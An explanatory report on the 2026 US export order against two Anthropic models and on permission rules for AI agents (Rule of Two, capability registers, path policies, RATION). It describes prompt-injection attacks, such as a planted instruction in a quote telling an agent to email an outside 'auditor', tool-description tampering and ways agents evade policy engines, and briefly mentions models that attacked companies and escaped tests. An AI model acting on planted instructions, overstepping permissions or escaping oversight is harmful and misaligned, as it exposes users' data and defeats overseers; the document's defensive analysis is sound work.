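Some may also find the policy inconsistent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. The bureau now reviews these applications case by case, subject to conditions. So a Chinese company may be able to buy some of the chips it needs special permission to rent in Malaysia. But both routes now require a licence, which is the consistency the government says it wants.

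Singapore's government is consulting affected companies about the costs. It said it does not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

### When a new permission changes the use

The counterpart for AI agents would be a duty to get approval again when a new permission changes what an agent can be used for. The approver could be a company's security team or, for the riskiest uses, a regulator. Suppose an office assistant may draft emails for a person to send, and its deployer then lets it send them without asking. The assistant's model and tools stay the same, just as the chips in Jakarta stay in the same racks, so a duty that applied only to new tools would not cover the change.

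This duty could not use a numerical threshold like the one for TPP, though. TPP works as a threshold because processing power roughly adds up, so two identical chips have twice the rating of one. Tools have no such unit, since a browser may add very little to one agent's risk of leaking mail but account for all of another's. The approval would have to describe the use in words, and what counted as a change would depend on the wording. If the approved use were "correspondence and scheduling", a deployer could connect a browser without asking anyone, but if it were "reads the user's mail and sends nothing outside the company", the browser would need fresh approval because web requests can carry data out.

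Agents can also be linked. Suppose the assistant has no browser but can hand tasks to a research agent that has one. A reviewer might approve each agent separately, even though together they can leak the user's mail. Counting them as one system would catch this, but the cloud companies' objection would also apply, since most of the agents in a large firm may share a file store. A narrower test would be whether information can pass from one agent to another without a person's approval.

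Identifying who must know is easier with AI agents than with chips, because the deployer usually grants the agent's permissions. The exception is when a tool's maker adds capabilities on its own server after the deployer has approved the tool.

The number of requests is a greater problem. If an assistant has five tools, each set to one of four permission levels, there are 15 ways to change a single tool's level at any moment, which is too many to review each one fully.

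### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with AI medical software, which makers want to retrain and improve after it goes on sale. Normally a maker must apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. The maker can then make the changes named in the plan without another application, provided it follows the plan.

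The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe each planned change, set out how the maker will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan might propose adding a third brand and state the number of test scans and the accuracy the program must reach on them. The maker can release the update if the program passes, but it has to apply again if it wants the program to find tumours as well, because that would be a new use.

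The risk assessment is especially relevant to agents because the FDA asks makers to consider each change alone, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all of them. A similar assessment for an agent would score each tool and examine how the tools interact.

A deployer's plan for the office assistant could list a calendar tool and permission to email colleagues, with a test for each. The reviewer would test the assistant once with all the planned changes in place. Under Spera's assumption, that test would also cover any subset of those changes. The deployer could then make the changes in any order and would need new approval only for a change outside the plan, such as permission to email strangers.

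Agents fit this scheme less well than medical software does. The maker of a stroke program controls its updates and can check them against scans that doctors have already diagnosed. An office assistant does too many different things for one such test. Its tools may also come from other companies that change them without notice, so the plan would have to specify tool versions and lapse when any of them changed. Plans would work best for narrow tools. Approving a plan that named a code interpreter would in effect approve thousands of unnamed changes, unless the plan also specified which files and networks the interpreter could reach.

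## The June 2026 order against two AI models

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use the company's two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had sent such "is-informed" letters before, notably to block sales of advanced chips to China. But law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

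Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that look like hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, for defending against cyberattacks.

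### Nineteen days offline

Lutnick's letter required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Read literally, this covered a Canadian in Boston on a student visa, an American on holiday in Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

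The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
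| 26 June | Still off | Licence requirement lifted for named organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted for everyone |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for approved US organisations |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick exempted organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. For a few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, which had more. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because they could name the companies that would get Mythos 5 but not the members of the public who used Fable 5.

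Four days later Lutnick lifted the rest of the requirement. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

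### A rule about military intelligence

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the catch-all rule for military-intelligence users and uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Like the nuclear rule, it allows officials to send an is-informed letter when they see an unacceptable risk. The second is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

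Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, yet the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of rule odd and notes that the letter named no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would want the models, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

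The government could argue that the risk is not confined to Russia, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Paris under a false name. But this argument would justify worldwide licences for almost anything. The pressure gauges that reached Iran in 2009 went through China, and officials did not respond by requiring licences to send such gauges to every country. The 2018 law may be a better basis for the letter's reach because it concerns the technology itself, but it would still have to apply to someone using a model that stays on Anthropic's computers.

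### What crosses the border

Rozenshtein separates three things an order like this might control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would therefore mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that these employees may include people needed to fix the safety problem.

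A model's outputs can also be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so an answer explaining how to make a controlled part might need a licence. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article written before the order, supports this view with tests by the Law Reform Institute. The institute worked with a specialist in US arms regulations to test models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of weapons or military equipment, although nobody checked the information by building anything. The article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering.

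This theory would support a control on answers that contain controlled technology. Most answers, such as a recipe or a meeting summary, contain none. Lutnick named the two models in his letter but did not say which outputs were the problem.

To cover ordinary users, the government had to treat access itself as an export. This conflicts with the bureau's published opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concern people abroad who use software remotely without receiving any technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions remain on the bureau's website. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act when the letter went out.

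The letter relied on the deemed-export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States, but that rule applies only to releases of technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item or having "potential access" to technology is not necessarily a release. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although engineers can sometimes work out source code from it.

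Harvard Law Review expects the government to respond by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign AI companies do this to its models. Distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts, but one conversation about a spreadsheet seems unlikely to help anyone copy the model.

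Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. If letting people use a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had arguably released Fable 5 to the public before the letter arrived. The government could answer that information counts as published only if people are free to pass it on, and users of Fable 5 have no copy to pass on.

The government's other legal options also had problems. Treasury sanctions deal with remote services more clearly, since they already cover some cloud services for Russia. But the law behind many US sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

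No court decided these questions. Judging by the published arguments, the weakest part of the order appears to be its claim that using a hosted model is an export. The November 2026 rule on data centres largely avoided this problem by attaching its licence requirement to chips.

### The list entry that nobody enforced

In June 2026 the Commerce Control List contained an entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the entry as a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

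According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the entry used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a better open model. The MTOPS threshold for computers had no such adjustment, so presidents repeatedly had to raise it. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also use an exception to send weights to any country not under an arms embargo.

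The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and GAO gives 15 May as the main compliance deadline. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told its officials not to enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster confirms that the data-centre rule removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026.

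To use the entry in June, the administration would have had to revive a rule that it had said would stifle American innovation. The entry also would not have kept anyone from using Fable 5, because it controlled the movement of model weights, and Anthropic's customers did not receive any.

A new list entry would have needed a technical definition of the danger, which the government had not published. As a narrower option for the future, Mayer Brown suggests that officials could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category, once they have identified the features that worry them. Every developer would then know which features were controlled. The letter let Lutnick act without specifying those features, but it left other companies guessing which of their models might be next.

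### The government, the company and the critics

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, so the order was a last resort. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

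In July Kessler told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. Outside testers, government bodies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and nobody had found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass could justify withdrawing a product, no leading developer could release a new model. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

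In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. If that is right, the order withheld something that foreigners could get elsewhere, much as the computer thresholds of the 1990s did once buyers could build clusters. The tests come from the company that the order affected, but outsiders can repeat them on the other models. The government has published no comparable evidence.

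Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation called both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The order could still have been reasonable. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats the safeguards broadly, and it says the model behind them is better at breaking into software than all but the most skilled people. Even a small chance of failure might be unacceptable with such a model. Officials would have had to argue that this chance had risen since 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 after testing its safeguards with the government.

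Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* accepts that such letters are a familiar tool but calls this one's breadth unprecedented. It also reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which lent the speculation some support. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. This was a request rather than an order, so the two cases are only partly comparable, but Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

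Some European lawmakers took the shutdown as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. A company in Lyon that had built a product on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a letter sent to another party. The de minimis rule gives foreign manufacturers a similar reason to avoid American parts, but they can at least calculate in advance whether it covers their products.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

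The only known legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business.

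Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access had returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question, so there is no ruling to stop the government from sending a similar letter or to help a company that receives one.

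### Whether a narrower order was possible

Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of the letter, while a new list entry would normally take months. Officials did not have to define a dangerous model or prove that any particular customer was dangerous. These are advantages over list-based controls when a threat might spread within days.

But a rule that covers all foreigners leaves little room for a partial response. If 100 million foreigners tried to use a model and a nationality check stopped 99% of them, one million would still get in without a licence. Just Security's article on outputs notes that civil penalties for export violations can apply even if the exporter is not at fault, so an imperfect check would have exposed Anthropic to many possible fines. Switching the models off for everyone was the only safe way to comply at short notice.

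Lutnick could have exempted some users from the start, as the 26 June letter did by listing organisations, many of which Anthropic presumably already knew. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the company's cybersecurity programme. If he had exempted trusted firms on 12 June, they would not have gone two weeks without a tool for defending their networks. An exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees would have let them help with the repair.

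Fable 5 was harder to restrict for only some users. An order limited to the countries in section 744.22 would have matched the cited rule better and left most customers unaffected. But people can hide their location, so officials would have had to accept reasonable checks, as they do when an exporter of pressure gauges has resolved every red flag.

In principle, the government could also have divided the model by permission. Fable 5 already refused many cybersecurity requests, and the government could have demanded that it temporarily refuse more. The eventual settlement was similar, since Fable 5 returned worldwide with a stricter classifier. On 12 June, however, the two sides disagreed about whether the classifiers could be trusted, so officials may have been unwilling to rely on a stricter setting before anyone had tested it.

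Tools would have been the least useful basis for restrictions in this case. The letter did not mention them, and the reported worry was about what the model could write. An order could perhaps have allowed Fable 5 in a chat window but not in an agent that runs code, but users could still have copied its text into their own tools. Anthropic also has no direct control over a tool that runs on a customer's computer. Limits on tools would make more sense for an agent that does harm by acting, like the Claude models that attacked real companies during tests because they had internet access. An order responding to those incidents could have required a sealed network without restricting use in a chat window.

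The letter also did not cover other agents with similar abilities, because it named specific models. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a customer could replace Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and keep every tool and permission. If Anthropic's tests are right, the modified agent could still have done what the Amazon report described.

### Voluntary testing, with the letter in reserve

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that this framework was the current process. He added that companies now know the bureau can restrict access to their models if they ignore it. Developers may therefore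 not see the framework as entirely voluntary.

Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter. He said they did not have to, although they do review licence applications. An exporter's request to sell one pressure gauge to China can therefore get more formal review from other departments than the order that shut down Fable 5 did. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply equally to everyone.

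Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for bypasses. The scale would rate how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. With an agreed scale, officials could say in advance how serious a bypass must be before they act. But the draft leaves governments free to ignore the scores, and it rates the bypass rather than the agent, so a bypass could get the same score in a chat window as in an agent that can run code.

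In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would let the US cybersecurity agency order leading developers to build in ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop, which published an opinion piece doubting that such switches would solve the problem. The power to throttle might let officials slow an agent or limit what it does without taking it away from everyone.

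## Permission rules that judge tools in combination

Accountants try not to let one employee control every step of a payment. A clerk who can add a supplier to the company's books may not also approve that supplier's invoices, because someone with both powers could invent a supplier and pay it. This principle, called separation of duties, lets an employee hold either power but not both. Companies, researchers and officials have begun to write similar rules for AI agents. The simplest rule forbids one combination of tools, while the most detailed ones require a check on every action an agent proposes.

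### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from three properties that an agent may have:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session, which is a stretch of work that starts with nothing from earlier work in the model's context. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the deployer must use another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to last until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

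Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta and a rule from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under that rule, programmers should not write code that combines all three of untrustworthy input, a language prone to memory errors, and high privileges.

An email assistant that reads new messages, searches the mailbox and sends replies has all three properties, and its deployer can remove any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. Restricting how it sends messages leaves the sending tool in place and changes only its permissions.

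Applying the rule is much easier than checking every combination. A deployer with twenty tools can label each one with the properties it brings, then check whether the tools together have all three. In Spera's terms, the rule is a list with a single smallest unsafe set. But the labels are coarse, so an assistant that can see a lunch calendar may get the same result as one that can see a bank's customer records. The rule also doesn't prevent harm that needs only two properties. An agent that reads only trusted instructions can still delete the wrong database, and Meta says the rule does not protect against such mistakes.

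The rule also appears in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). Its example is an agent that answers email automatically, with no guarantee that incoming messages are safe and no limit on the sensitive information it can access. The authority says this configuration "should not be allowed".

The AEPD counts writing to the agent's own long-term memory as an action. The rule applies to one session at a time, so an agent could otherwise store a stranger's instruction in one session and follow it in a later one. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum that deals only with cybersecurity. An agent that satisfies it could still break data protection law, for example by collecting more personal data than it needs.

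### Registers of capabilities

A register covers many more dangers and lists controls for each. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes one called the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It rates capabilities, such as running code or searching the internet, rather than tools, because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do several. GitHub's MCP server, for example, can both read code and change it.

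Each entry links a capability, or some other part of the agent, to a way it can fail and the harm that follows. The entry for internet access includes the risk that a malicious website will inject instructions. The controls for that entry include filtering web content and using a structured search service instead of copying whole pages. The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and applies the controls where both scores reach its thresholds.

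Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents:

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Risks that apply | 38 | 48 |
| Risks that reach the thresholds | 10 | 25 |

The research agent's 10 risks require 17 controls. The difference between the agents is partly because the coding agent's owner has a lower likelihood threshold. The examples show how much work the method involves, but not whether the controls prevent harm.

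The coding agent has twice as many capability risks as the research agent, which implies 20 and 10 respectively, and another 28 risks are common to both. A new capability adds its own entries regardless of what else the agent can do. The register therefore misses interactions, as a control list does. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge this by listing "combinatorial risks" among those that may remain after an organisation has applied the controls. An organisation could add entries for dangerous pairs of capabilities, but only after identifying them.

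Singapore's national framework leaves more to judgement. The country launched it in January, according to a ministry press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

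The May version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space", which is everything it can do with its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Organisations then consider factors such as access to sensitive data, whether the agent can only read or also write, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

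One of the recommended methods, taint tracing, does cover combinations. A security team maps every route untrusted data can take through a system. The map could show a route from a stranger's email, through the model, to a web request that carries private data. But IMDA gives no formula for weighing the risk factors together, so two organisations could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

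### Rules about what came before

If an agent is allowed to read customer records and send email, ordinary permissions let it do these in either order. Sending a newsletter before opening the records is harmless, but sending one afterwards could leak them. Under a path policy, whether an action is allowed depends on what the agent has already done.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function:

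π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- A is the agent, with registered details such as its purpose.
- P is its path so far, meaning each completed step with its inputs and outputs.
- s* is the action it proposes to take next.
- Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read restricted data.

The number is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. A program called a policy engine sits between the agent and its tools, and combines the results of n policies:

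v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, the engine allows the action, pauses it (for example, to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task.

Suppose an agent has to prepare a report and email it to a client. The organisation rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 4. Under its leak policy, an outgoing message's score is the highest rating of any data the agent has read, divided by 4. Under its approval policy, the score is 1 for an outgoing message that nobody has approved, and 0 otherwise.

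| Proposed action | Leak policy | Approval policy | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer database (level 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read financial database (level 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email the report | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Email the report after a person approves | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If the organisation blocks everything above 0.5, it will stop even the approved email, but a limit of 0.8 will let the email through. Someone also has to decide which tools count as outgoing, and web browsing should be one of them.

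The formula for v gives the true chance of at least one violation only if the policies are violated independently, which is unlikely when two of them concern the same email. Adding policies can also raise v. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a v of 0.65, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set could block actions that no single policy would.

The paper's wider aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all the organisation's agents while keeping expected violations within a risk budget, B. If B is 0.1, the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. Keeping to the budget requires scores that match real violation rates, and nobody yet has enough labelled records to check whether they do. Kyvvu, the authors' company, sells an engine that treats the scores as severity ratings instead. The paper reports no experiments.

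Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested simpler rules of this kind on recorded runs. Their five rules require approval before an agent deletes something, turns off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or changes a device or setting. In logical notation, the rule for deletion is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

Whenever the agent takes a destructive action, an approval for it must appear earlier in the record. In one run, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a confirmation tool and deleted the record. The checker ignored the first two steps and raised no alarm, because the confirmation came before the deletion. In another run, it flagged an export that had no approval.

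The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks built from chains of tool calls, most of which look harmless on their own. On AgentDojo, a public test set of attacks that use planted text to hijack an agent, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, or 70.1%. In about a quarter of these cases, they raised the alarm only at the last harmful step.

The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). In banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of the attacks but flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the rules in force, so these figures show how often the rules might interrupt harmless work, not how many tasks would fail.

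The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so every risky action looked unapproved, and a plain list of risky actions would have given the same results. This part of the test therefore provides little evidence about whether looking at the path helps. More specific rules, such as checking where a payee's details came from, were better at distinguishing attacks from legitimate work. But a simple version of this check relied on text that an attacker could plant, and one planted line defeated it in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them solved this problem.

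### A budget that runs down during a task

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, describe a system from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities that adds up an agent's activity during a task. For each quantity it tracks, the test before a tool call is:

total so far + amount in the proposed call ≤ limit

RATION takes some limits from the user's request, such as "send at most three emails", and others from earlier, harmless runs of similar tasks. It counts tool calls, calls that write or execute something, and tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), and normally limits each to the 95th percentile of the earlier runs. It also restricts the agent to the tools those runs used, and to any recipients or other values the user has specified.

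One example involves a request for a price quote:

1. The user asks the agent to process the request and send an acknowledgement to a named person.
2. A language model sorts the task into a category with its usual limits, and records the named person as the only permitted recipient.
3. The agent opens the quote, which contains a planted instruction to email it to an outside "auditor" and add the auditor to the system.
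4. The agent tries to send the email, and RATION blocks it because the recipient is not permitted.
5. The agent keeps following the planted instruction until it exceeds the limit on write and execute calls. RATION holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider.
6. The agent abandons the planted instruction and finishes the original task.

After each pause, RATION raises the limit by half. A limit of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5, so a persistent agent can get past it, but limits that users state are firm.

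Du and colleagues tested RATION on four public sets of tasks, using GPT-5.4 for DTap and the older GPT-4.1 for the other three. Each cell shows the result without a defence, then with RATION.

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
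| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION reduced the agent's usefulness by at most five percentage points, on AgentDyn, and that drop is well within the margin of error. A cruder defence that removed tools beforehand let only 11.2% of attacks succeed on DTap, but the agent completed just 27.3% of its tasks under attack. On DTap's telecom tasks, an agent with RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended one.

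Most of the protection came from enforcing limits in users' requests. On AgentDyn, enforcing the request's limits on single actions cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding its limits on totals cut it to 9.1%. Adding the list of usual tools lowered the rate to 5.9%. Limits based on past activity lowered it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom tasks, limits based on past activity prevented no further attacks.

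They may be more useful when there is no attacker. In 12 test tasks, a web page that the agent needed was missing. The agent did something unsafe in 10 of them without a defence, typically by searching places the user had not mentioned, and in none with RATION.

When an agent gains a tool, RATION would block that tool in every familiar category of task until the deployer had recorded new runs, because the tool does not appear in any earlier run. Du and colleagues tried using invented tasks to set the limits. This worked almost as well against attacks, but on ASB the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

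RATION also assumes that tool descriptions are genuine. When the researchers optimised attacks against it on the telecom tasks, up to 15.7% succeeded, all by altering those descriptions. Restoring trusted descriptions cut the success rate to 1.2%, so a deployer would still need something like signed connectors.

A running total is also a poor measure of the risk from combining tools. One email can leak a whole customer list but counts as only one call. Du and colleagues note that the current version does not cover relationships across several tools. A path policy could cover them if someone had written one for that combination.

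### General-purpose and home-made tools

All these rules work less well when one tool can do many things. If an agent writes and runs a script that reads the customer database and posts it on a website, this may appear to a policy engine as a single step called "run code". Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in a closed environment that reports each operation separately, but nobody has fully worked out how to connect that environment to the engine.

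RATION's results fit this explanation. With GPT-5.4, it cut the success rate of attacks from 40.6% to 4.0% on DTap's customer-service tasks, but only from 69.7% to 35.3% on coding tasks. Free-form tools cannot be the whole reason, because the rate fell even less on medical tasks.

A deployer can apply the Rule of Two crudely to a code tool by assuming that the tool has every property its environment allows. In a register, code execution is one capability with a fixed set of risks, however much the code can access. IMDA points out that an agent that controls a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them.

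An agent that can write code can make its own tools. It might write a function that sends email without using the email tool that the policy engine checks. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash of the agent's approved definition and comparing it with the current one at the start of each task. If anyone has changed the instructions or added a tool, the agent has to register again. This would catch a change that lasts until the next task, but not a function that the agent writes and uses within one task. For high-risk uses, they recommend limiting code execution or confining it to a closed environment.

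### Several agents, each within its limits

Splitting work among agents can reduce what each one can do. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one with unrestricted access. But the agents together may still have the combination that the split was meant to remove. An assistant that reads mail and a research agent that browses the web may each satisfy the Rule of Two, but if they exchange information, a deployer would have to apply the rule to both together.

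Path policies handle this with the shared record, Σ. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a financial firm has an advisory agent, a trading agent and a rule against sharing deal information between the two sides. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then tries to assign the trading agent a task. Each agent has permission for what it does, but the shared record includes what the advisory agent has read, so the policy returns 1.

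This works only if the record is up to date. Kyvvu's record can lag when many agents act at once, and Kyvvu could then miss a violation. The researchers also haven't settled how much of one agent's history should count against another agent that uses its work. At a minimum, they would pass on the highest sensitivity level and any restrictions on sharing.

RATION's totals cover one task at a time. If ten tasks may each send three emails, together they can send thirty. A limit for the whole organisation would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which agents stop when the limit is reached.

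Some failures involve no forbidden action. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount to protect revenue. Testing each agent alone could miss the conflict.

### Who would have to run the checks

An exporter usually learns little about how anyone uses a pressure gauge after shipping it, but a policy engine receives each action an agent proposes before it happens, along with a record of what the agent has already read. The deployer can therefore give an agent both a mailbox and a browser, and block a web request that would carry private mail.

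Only someone who controls the connection between the agent and its tools can do this, usually the deployer or a company that runs agents for it. A customer of an outside agent service may receive only logs, which let it discover a violation but not prevent one. A model provider could check the tool calls its model produces, but it would not know about a bank's internal barriers unless the bank told it. Regulators could require such checks and inspect the records, but they could hardly approve each call.

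OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the deploying company's security team responsible for checking who an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within bounds, even when a valid credential lets the agent into a system.

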